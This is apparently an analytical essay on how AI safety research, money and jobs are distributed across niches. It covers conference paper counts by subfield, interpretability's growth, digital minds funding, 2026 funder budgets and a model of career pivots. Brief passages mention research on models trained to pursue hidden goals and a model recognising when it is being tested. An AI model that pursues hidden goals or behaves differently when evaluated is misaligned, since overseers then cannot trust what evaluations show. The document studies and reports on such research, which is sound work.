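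A field can be much too small while one of its niches has too much money, and figures for the whole field may not show it. Suppose a funder gives $10 million to each of four niches. The next year it has $140 million, and gives $10 million to each of eleven niches and $30 million to a twelfth that has become fashionable. If the niches are equally important and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does a third as much good in the fashionable niche as in any of the others. But the average good done per dollar across the funder's grants falls by 11%, which a grantmaker judging by impression could reasonably describe as about the same.

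Coefficient Giving's technical grants seem to have grown partly by spreading into new areas. In a comment on Mendel's post, a colleague wrote that Mendel's knowledge of interpretability and theory had led to more grants in those fields, across more varied sub-areas. The colleague expected new grantmakers to open up other areas that the team was neglecting. Hazell also recommends looking for opportunities in sub-areas "where we are not yet seeing strong diminishing returns", which leaves open whether returns have already fallen in others. When a reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some good grantees could usefully spend more, but that the extra spending would not meet the funder's standard.

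None of this shows that any particular niche is overfull, and there is better evidence that some are empty. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving suggests that most activities that would help have no significant project working on them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. The gaps include policy work in many countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. Dickens reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* and concluded that too few people were trying to get governments and companies to adopt what researchers recommend.

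Setup costs are a good reason to send several people or a large grant to a new niche at once. But if six researchers are enough to get it going, setup costs are not a reason for a two-hundredth to join.

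## What happened to research topics

Between 2019 and 2026, AI safety research grew from almost nothing to about a twelfth of the papers at the main machine learning conferences. It grew very unevenly, which allows a partial test of the rival explanations of crowding. If people go where few others are, small niches should attract a good share of the newcomers. If people choose work that is easy to start or publish, the large niches should keep growing.

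### Papers at three conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A team used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
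| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The total number of papers accepted by the conferences more than quadrupled, so safety's share rose about 25-fold.

The model also placed each of the 2,328 safety papers in one of 17 subfields.

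| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training (training models to act as intended) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards (filters and other protections around a model) | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 164 |
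| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of idealised agents) | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned system can do) | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers misalign on purpose, to study them) | 5 |
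| Biological risk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

The four largest subfields contain 73% of the papers, while control, model organisms and AI welfare have 16 papers between them. Researchers seem to crowd into the topics that are easiest to publish, but they also open up new niches, at least when the work suits a conference. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing.

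Much safety work doesn't suit a conference. The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and forum posts, which make up a large part of the field's output. This omission matters most for small niches. The count includes nine papers on control in eight years, but researchers published at least 22 papers and posts on it in the twelve months to November 2025. The team describes its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the safety field.

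The labels are also debatable, because the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics, such as models that make up facts, is unclear. A paper also counts the same whether it addresses a serious risk or is only vaguely relevant to one.

### Authors from outside the safety network

The team then searched the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one.

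Nine papers are too few for much of a comparison, but the later figures follow the same pattern. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link over the whole period: about a third of the papers before 2026 and a sixth of those in 2026. The team thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%.

Authors credited Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, in only 120 papers, or about one in twenty. They credited the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers.

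Most of the outsiders probably don't choose topics by neglectedness. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post by a former quantitative trader who was new to the field, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. The writer started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, confidently classified as safety research. The writer came to believe that the vast majority were by people building academic careers, who need novel papers that other academics will cite. This is a guess about motives based on reading summaries, and the writer did not ask the researchers themselves. But it fits the subfield table better than a general search for empty niches does.

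If outsiders write five-sixths of the papers and mostly don't use the neglectedness rule, the rule can't explain much of the growth in large subfields such as interpretability. It could still matter a great deal in small ones such as control, which twenty people who all read the same forum post could transform.

Outsiders also make it harder to judge how neglected a niche is. Someone who counts only the people at well-known safety organisations will underestimate the resources in any niche that academics like. Adversarial robustness, for example, has 298 conference papers, though it may look nearly empty from inside the safety network.

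The team recorded each paper's subfield and any safety affiliation, so a comparison would show whether researchers with a safety affiliation choose smaller subfields than those without one. If both groups choose much the same subfields, neglectedness probably influences research topics less than the field's advice suggests.

### Counts that include people and forum posts

In September 2025 a forum writer estimated that technical AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, and that organisations doing policy and other non-technical work had about 490. The same writer's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100.

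The writer gave each organisation a single category, so the figures for individual niches are rough. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count towards interpretability, but none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, even though Nanda runs an interpretability team there. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Commenters also pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

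Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes a survey of technical work from the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers gathered more than 3,000 links from preprints, forums and newsletters, filtered them with language models, and checked the results by hand. They kept about 800, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The increase overstates the field's growth, because the reviewers say they also looked harder. They put growth at around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360.

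The three counts give quite different pictures of the same niches.

| Niche | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Papers and posts in the year to November 2025 | Staff at safety organisations, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | about 200 | about 120 |
| Evaluations, without red-teaming | 55 | about 125 | about 100 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 17 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 10 | 8 |
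| Control | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Digital minds | 2 | not covered | no category |

The categories don't match exactly, and the reviewers could list the same work under several headings. But interpretability is the largest niche in every count, and evaluations look far bigger once the count includes people and informal publications. Shallow Review gave evaluations their own top-level section because there was so much to cover.

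Much of the growth in evaluations came from governments. The UK AI Security Institute alone employs half of the 100 staff. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built on a database of events, grants and preprints, records no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of that came from Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Some of these figures are budgets for whole institutes over several years, so the amount that has reached evaluators is smaller.

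The UK and the United States founded their AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. They presumably wanted to be able to test powerful models, and would have wanted this even if philanthropists had already funded evaluations well. A philanthropist who chose evaluations in 2023 because the topic had no grants would have counted the grants correctly, but the count would have been a poor forecast because several governments entered the field within two years.

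Companies did something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as safety research and became a standard way to prepare commercial models. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, while people in the field stopped treating RLHF as a separate safety topic. If they moved to other problems because companies were working on RLHF, they followed the neglectedness rule.

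Agent foundations, by contrast, lost researchers. Work on large language models made its abstract theory less convincing to donors, and in 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the research began, switched to communications and policy. The topic looks extremely neglected, with eight people left on the list, but many capable people have spent years on it and moved on. The low number is therefore weaker evidence that a ninth person would be valuable than it would be in a niche nobody had tried.

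### Interpretability grows from a handful of people to hundreds

By any count, interpretability was neglected in 2020. The best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Nanda discussed its growth in July 2025 with Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast and estimated that the branch had gone from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 34 preprints on it in 2020 and 657 in 2025. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of conference papers on interpretability for all years.)

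Those figures look like a rush into one niche, but the rest of safety research was growing just as quickly.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | All safety preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

From 2021 to 2025, interpretability preprints increased 9.5-fold and safety preprints almost 11-fold. Interpretability grew more slowly than safety until 2024, then more than doubled in a year. The two columns come from separate keyword searches, so the interpretability count is not an exact share of the safety count. But they suggest that for most of this period interpretability grew mainly because safety research did, and that any rush into interpretability in particular came late.

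Nanda told Wiblin that people should expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He said this was mainly because its puzzles appeal strongly to technical people and it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as control and model organisms. It also needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. None of these reasons involves neglectedness, and they fit Wentworth's argument that people across the field stay with problems on which they can make visible progress.

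AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar explanation more harshly. It says the niche attracts researchers who like neat explanations, and suggests that the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers has had more influence than the results. If so, people were partly following a prominent leader, which is how an information cascade can start.

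Philanthropic grants seem to have played a small direct part in interpretability research. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and calculates that the niche has about 37 times as many preprints as that sum would predict. The true figure for grants must be higher, since $83.6 million in the database has no topic attached or went to work on capabilities. Companies also employ many of the researchers, and investors put $50 million into one interpretability start-up, Goodfire. A donor could therefore have truthfully said that interpretability received few grants, even though more people were working on it than on almost any other safety topic.

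Meanwhile, people kept calling interpretability neglected. In September 2025, two months after describing it as oversubscribed, Nanda told aspiring researchers that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect it. The two statements could both be true, because he was now comparing interpretability with all of machine learning, and in the podcast he had compared it with other safety research. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes that draw heavily on Nanda's writing, calls mechanistic interpretability "arguably one of the most crucial and neglected parts of AI safety". That claim is hard to defend, because it compares interpretability with other parts of AI safety, and interpretability is the largest of them.

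Nanda would like far more people to work on every part of AI safety, including interpretability. He thinks many people in the field worry too much about neglectedness and overestimate how easily researchers can move between subfields. He believes he would be much less effective outside interpretability, because he enjoys its problems and is motivated by quick results. But he advises people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected subfield.

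Nanda thought scalable oversight and adversarial robustness, among other areas, got too little discussion. The conferences have 164 papers on scalable oversight and 298 on adversarial robustness. He may well be right that few people approach these topics with advanced AI in mind, but a newcomer who wants to follow his advice should look at what academics have already done.

### Crowded or disappointing

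A niche can be crowded without being disappointing, and disappointing without being crowded. If it grows from ten people to 200 while its importance and tractability stay the same, the logarithmic model implies that the next person adds a twentieth as much as before. This drop is due to crowding, so if half the people left, the value of the next person would double. A niche is disappointing if the work turns out to be, say, half as useful as everyone had hoped. The next person then adds half as much as expected, whether the niche has ten people or 200, and people leaving would not remove that shortfall.

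The criticism in AI Frontiers is almost entirely about a decade of methods that looked promising and then failed. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In another case, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences, but the pattern vanished in a different set. The essay concludes that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. Its writer works on representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons, and recommends that approach instead.

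Nanda also gave up hope of fully understanding a model, but drew a different conclusion. In 80,000 Hours' transcript of the interview, he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it is "a medium big deal". He didn't want to cut investment massively, wasn't sure that the expected value of entering the niche had fallen substantially, and saw many more clearly useful projects than before.

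He could point to some successes. In one test, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The winning team used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Separately, Nanda and his colleagues found that probes, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity, could detect when a user was making a harmful request, even if the user had tricked the model into answering. The sparse autoencoders they tested did worse on that task.

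Nanda's view and the view in AI Frontiers both imply that an undecided newcomer should probably choose something other than interpretability. They differ on what an experienced researcher with a talent for the work should do. That person may still do more good in interpretability than in an unfamiliar niche if the field is merely crowded, but talent and experience are a weaker reason to stay if the approach itself is failing.

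*Have we already lost?* (2026) provides some evidence that crowding did not cause the disappointment. It finds that none of the ambitious technical agendas of 2024 had "really paid off in a massive way". It lists mechanistic interpretability alongside much smaller efforts, such as the Alignment Research Center's attempt to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave. That centre had four people in the 2025 headcount. If agendas with four people and agendas with hundreds both fell short of their ambitions, the cause was probably the difficulty of the problems.

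Interpretability researchers have since changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team moved from reverse-engineering models to safety problems on which it can test progress with today's systems. The team also found that its skills transfer well to neglected problems outside traditional interpretability. If that is true of other teams, crowding in interpretability does less lasting harm than crowding in a niche whose specialists have skills that don't transfer.

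By 2026 companies were using interpretability in their safety checks. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release using a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The results indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that methods like this can be useful without providing real understanding, because the text they produce may describe reasoning that isn't in the model's activity. The argument in 2026 is therefore mainly about which kind of interpretability to do and how far to trust it.

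Parts of the niche seem to respond slowly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods were still the largest interpretability category in the shallow review for the year to November 2025, with 44 papers and posts, compared with three for pragmatic interpretability. Some of the 44 came out before the announcement, and the pragmatic category was new. But Nanda also mentioned people still doing the kinds of work that had been popular three years earlier, such as explaining how small models perform simple algorithms. If newcomers learn the niche from old tutorials, they may crowd into its least useful parts while the rest has plenty of room.

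### Digital minds after Good Ventures said no

Researchers on digital minds study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how society should respond to that possibility. This field is a useful contrast with interpretability because its funding history is unusually public.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, decided to stop funding several small areas and, by default, to enter no new ones. *An update from Good Ventures* lists digital minds as an area that Open Philanthropy staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Good Ventures was therefore mostly declining to expand, although a Rethink Priorities staff member estimated that the decision had also cost the organisation significant funding for digital sentience work.

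Moskovitz gave some of his reasons in the comments. Each new area took some of his time and energy, however little money it needed, and he found that hard to justify where he lacked conviction. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about such areas lead them. These reasons are more about his attention than about how much good the next dollar could do, so other donors had little reason to treat his absence as evidence against the niche. Open Philanthropy invited interested donors to get in touch.

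In 2025 *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a consortium that Longview Philanthropy hosted with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The consortium offered research fellowships, career transition fellowships and grants for applied projects. The announcement said digital sentience had been "seriously overlooked" but was now attracting more interest. For example, 22 of the 123 pages in the report that Anthropic published with Claude 4 dealt with the model's possible moral status.

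On 1 October 2025 Good Ventures changed its mind and became open to funding digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. In little over a year, the niche had gone from losing its most likely large funder to having at least three others, and the first might return. Three of the funders worked together and Good Ventures announced each of its decisions publicly, so the funders were not rushing in blindly.

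Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 24 July 2026, offered grants typically of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships paying $55,000 to $150,000 a year. It also lists signs that people had been entering the digital minds field: MATS and several other training programmes had started projects on the subject, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired people within the previous year to work on it.

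Longview still saw the small number of people as the main obstacle to progress, and thought research on which AI systems might be sentient should be at least ten times larger. Longview was inviting applications, so it had an interest in saying this, but the sums involved make a shortage of people plausible. A $2 million grant would pay for 13 to 36 years of research at Longview's fellowship rates, which is a lot in such a small niche. Funding can therefore grow much faster than the number of people who know how to use it.

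In *New funding opportunity on digital minds from Longview*, Freitas-Groff, who leads Longview's work on digital minds, also describes how the priorities had changed since the previous year, noting a lot of progress on whether models can report accurately on their own internal states. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* singles out narrower questions as especially neglected, such as what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad. Naming these questions is more useful to an applicant than calling the whole niche neglected, because it indicates where the last round of work left gaps.

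Funders paid for positions in digital minds, and companies hired people to work on the topic. There is no sign that the niche has filled, but outsiders have very little evidence to judge by. As of November 2026, Manifund could find no working public page for Longview's digital minds fund, no figure for its size and no open call for proposals. Macroscopic expects to give up to $100 million this year, but across several causes, including digital minds and animal welfare. Counts of research don't help much either, because the shallow review excludes work on AI rights, the 2025 headcount has no category for digital minds, and philosophers and lawyers seldom publish at machine learning conferences.

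### Value and motives

All these counts measure how much work a niche receives. A newcomer also needs to know how important and tractable the niche is, but nobody has produced estimates of either that can be compared across niches.

The conference team considered scoring papers by how much they help with existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes contradict one another. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used Claude to score papers for novelty and applicability, but advises readers not to rely much on the scores. Without reliable estimates, nobody can say whether the next researcher would do more good in interpretability, which has 657 conference papers, or in control, which has nine.

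The counts also don't show why people chose a niche. Someone who joined interpretability because it seemed neglected is counted the same way as someone who liked the tutorials or whose supervisor already worked on it. A short survey of first-time authors could separate these groups by asking which other topics they had considered and how many people they thought were already working on each. Comparing their guesses with the published counts would show whether crowding comes from people who misjudge how full a niche is or from people who know how full it is and don't mind.

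## What happened to money and jobs

Money can enter or leave a niche much faster than research papers appear. AI risk funding has surged twice in the past five years. The first surge, in 2022, came mainly from one donor and collapsed within nine months. The second began in 2025 and is still growing.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, a project of the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI and pandemics. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications. By its June 2022 update, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its areas. In November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

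Nobody seems to have counted how many people changed careers because of the fund. In 2026 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that AI safety funding had roughly doubled, and that many donors had quit the jobs that funded their giving in order to start safety organisations. A few months later, by this account, funding was back at its old level, but more people were competing for it. The commenter thought that perhaps hundreds had made costly decisions they came to regret. Both figures are guesses from one person's memory.

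Suppose a field has $10 million, enough to support 100 people at $100,000 each. A new donor doubles the money, and another 100 people join. When the donor stops giving, 60 of the newcomers want to stay. The field then has 160 people and money for 100, so three in eight must leave or work unpaid.

The newcomers in this example misjudged how long the money would last, though nobody misjudged how crowded the field was. Coefficient Giving concluded from the collapse that its next dollar would do more than twice as much good as it had thought, but the collapse also made life harder for anyone who had just changed careers and needed a grant. The episode is weak evidence about herding into a particular niche, because the fund spread its money widely. It is better evidence that people respond quickly when a funder announces a large budget.

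### Three times as much money in a year

Manifund's funder bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, compares what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 with what it is likely to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
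| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | about $17m | about $53m |

The rows add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses and some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own.

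The first three funders account for about three-quarters of the increase, and all three figures are uncertain. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, although Coefficient Giving has said it is on track to commit that much to AI safety, security and field-building. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on grants of just over $130 million that it was finalising in June and had not listed publicly by November. But even if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview stayed at $60 million, the 2026 total would be about 2.6 times the 2025 total.

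Funders can't always predict their own giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, expected its main 2026 round to recommend $14–28 million but recommended about $63 million. It expected one of the round's three tracks to receive $2–4 million, but that track received $31 million. Anyone relying on the forecast would have underestimated the track's funding by a factor of roughly eight to sixteen.

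The funders are also less independent than they appear in the table. Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and has backed Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform. Different evaluators choose the grants, which preserves some independence, but a change in Moskovitz's views or wealth could still affect several funders at once.

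### Money that has not arrived yet

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of charitable money that depend on those shares:

- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic has not said when the fund will give it away.
- Employees have pledged shares that were worth about $23 billion at $95 each, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. Most of these employees can't sell for up to 180 days.
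- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83. These pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their shares.

The first two pools together were worth about $156 billion when the share price was around $95. Four days later, the price was $87.64 and the pools were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion drop is more than six times all the AI safety giving that Manifund expects this year.

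Nobody knows how much will go to AI risk. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. If 5% of the $144 billion went to AI safety over five years, the field would receive about $1.4 billion a year, more than three-quarters of the 2026 total. That could transform the field, but a person who quits a job now because of this possible funding is taking much the same risk as people took in 2022.

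The OpenAI Foundation is already making grants, though mostly in other fields. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

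Much of that money is for health and community projects. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* dates the first $100 million of life sciences grants to April. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. The foundation's AI resilience programme covers biological and cyber defences, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The $130 million it was finalising in June is about 13% of the $1 billion, and only part of that $130 million will go to model safety. A donor who stops funding model safety because the country's richest charity has taken an interest in it could be stopping too early.

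### Too few people to assess the grants

Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they divided this year's $1.85 billion equally, each would have to allocate between $31 million and $62 million.

Hazell made the estimate before much of this year's hiring. Manifund counted roughly 30 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams in the summer and 43 in the autumn. But some hiring across the field only moves evaluators from one funder to another. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at the science foundation Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Manifund could find no named successor by November. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on two calls for AI safety proposals by the summer, but had announced no awards by 1 November.

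Evaluators who are short of time can overfill a niche even if they know which niches are neglected. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $5 million grant to a familiar interpretability group after a week's work, but needs eight weeks to find and vet a $1 million project in a new niche. She can place $5 million a week in interpretability but only $125,000 a week in the new niche, a fortieth as much. If her time is the only constraint, she does the most good by funding interpretability until a dollar there does only a fortieth as much good as a dollar in the new niche.

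A minimum standard for grants limits the damage. If a funder refuses any grant that does less than half as much good per dollar as the new niche would, she will turn to the new niche much sooner. But a funder under pressure to spend quickly may be tempted to lower that standard.

Manifund's bulletin breaks spending down by funder, not by niche, so it can't show how often this happens. It suggests that people with unfamiliar ideas have few places to apply. Six of the 13 funders take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million, less than 8% of the total. Most of the others find projects themselves or invite proposals on topics they choose. Coefficient Giving, for example, takes applications for training programmes and through Project Tailwind, but finds most of its grants through its own research.

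Small grants became scarcer while total funding rose. Until 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year in 100–200 grants. Its database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million, and the fund closed in August 2026. BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 grants worth about $9 million. This is some evidence that funders eventually notice and fill gaps, though too late for people who needed small grants in 2025.

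### Research charities and lobbying groups

One dispute about uneven funding concerns two kinds of American nonprofit. Research organisations are usually charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which allows them only limited lobbying. Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but donors generally can't deduct their gifts.

In 2026 a forum writer argued that research charities had plenty of money while lobbying groups were still very short of it, and urged individual donors to give to lobbying groups instead. The writer had an interest in the claim, because they were starting a donor advisory service for neglected areas, but they also had good reasons for it. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, can't pay for political campaigns and faces severe limits on supporting lobbying. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing, looked for projects that would appeal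 to a wide range of donors, which tends to exclude contentious work.

Even if the writer is right about established research charities, a researcher with a new idea may still get no funding, because funders have too few people to assess proposals.

Lobbying has some large donors. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That would do little to reassure people who want to stop AI development altogether. One commenter on the forum post feared that money from Anthropic's staff would go overwhelmingly to technical research and crowd out the industry's opponents.

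Lobbying is also very hard to evaluate. An AI governance grantmaker said in an interview that even experienced advocates have little idea which of their actions made a difference, and often disagree about it. Critics reply that few governance grantmakers have done direct advocacy, so they may be poor judges of it.

The legal limits are the strongest part of the case for funding lobbying. They keep the largest foundation's money out for a reason unrelated to how much good it would do, so the shortage is less likely to mean that informed funders looked and found nothing worthwhile. An individual donor not bound by those limits may therefore have an advantage, if the lobbying works.

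### Hundreds of applicants and unfilled posts

A spring 2026 review of hiring needs estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships this year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Safety organisations had about 1,110 full-time staff in the 2025 headcount, so this year's fellows would outnumber them by about two to one.

Those organisations had about 400 staff in 2022, so they have added fewer than 240 a year since then. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 fellows did so, they would need 1,600 positions in one year. The mismatch is probably smaller, because some people complete more than one fellowship and others join companies, universities or governments. This year's extra money should also create jobs, but hiring would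 still have to speed up greatly to employ all these fellows.

Employers still struggle to fill many posts.

| Type of work | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Recent fellows | Senior researchers, research managers, security specialists |
| Policy | Applicants to governance fellowships | People with both technical and policy knowledge, experienced political operators |
| Operations | Applicants for general posts | Heads of operations, and experienced staff who know the field |
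| Grantmaking | Little evidence | People with good judgement and wide knowledge of the field |

The review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, and its policy evidence is thin and partly dates from 2023.

In research, the shortage of senior staff helps cause the surplus of juniors. New researchers need supervision, so an organisation without enough supervisors hires only people who can already work alone and rejects many who could have done well with some help. Recent advances in AI have also increased the demand for experienced people relative to juniors.

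Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. In a separate set of interviews, 18 experienced professionals described trying to enter the field, and seven people described hiring or developing talent for it. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and several judged candidates partly by which events they had attended and whether they knew the community's vocabulary.

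Employers have reasons to be cautious when hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters complained of AI-written applications and of candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another organisation found that some people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in trial work. But one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who immediately looked qualified. Most of the applicants in these interviews had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had worse experiences than usual.

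The student who worried about career advice in 2019 expected recruits to compete for the same few jobs, which seems to have happened in junior research. The student also expected the shortage to end once the recruits were ready, but it persists because employers mostly need people who take more than a few months to train.

### What a candidate risks and what the field gains

The forum post *advice to pivot into ai safety is reasonably failure prone* uses dollars of equivalent donations to model whether someone with a good career elsewhere should join this competition. It separates private costs to the candidate from social costs to the field as a whole.

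The candidate is Alice, a senior software engineer who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a safety job. In a simplified version of the model, let c be the yearly cost of her search, n the number of applications she makes in a year, p the chance that each one succeeds, and G everything she would gain from the job, including the satisfaction of doing good. The search is worthwhile for her if

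n·p·G > c

or equivalently if

p > c/(n·G)

Suppose Alice's job search costs $60,000 a year, she makes 20 applications a year, and a new job is worth $300,000 more to her than her present one. She breaks even if each application has a 1% chance of success. Ten applications over six months would then give her slightly less than a 10% chance of a job, so it can be rational for her to search even though she would fail about nine times out of ten. Her real chances may be worse, since whatever makes her unsuitable for one job probably makes her unsuitable for similar ones.

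The field gains less than Alice does when she succeeds. If she hadn't applied, the employer would have hired somebody else, so she adds only the difference between them. To see how much this matters, suppose K people apply for N one-year posts and employers always choose the best. Suppose also that a randomly chosen applicant would do m dollars' worth of good, and that ability follows an exponential distribution, in which excellent candidates are uncommon but not wildly better than the rest. The average person hired then does good worth about

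m·(1 + ln(K/N))

but one more applicant adds only about

m·N/K

The table uses 50 posts and m = $100,000.

| Applicants | Chance of a post | Good done by the average hire | Good Alice expects if she counts all of it | Expected gain to the field from one more applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | $169,000 | $85,000 | $50,000 |
| 250 | 20% | $261,000 | $52,000 | $20,000 |
| 500 | 10% | $330,000 | $33,000 | $10,000 |
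| 1,000 | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

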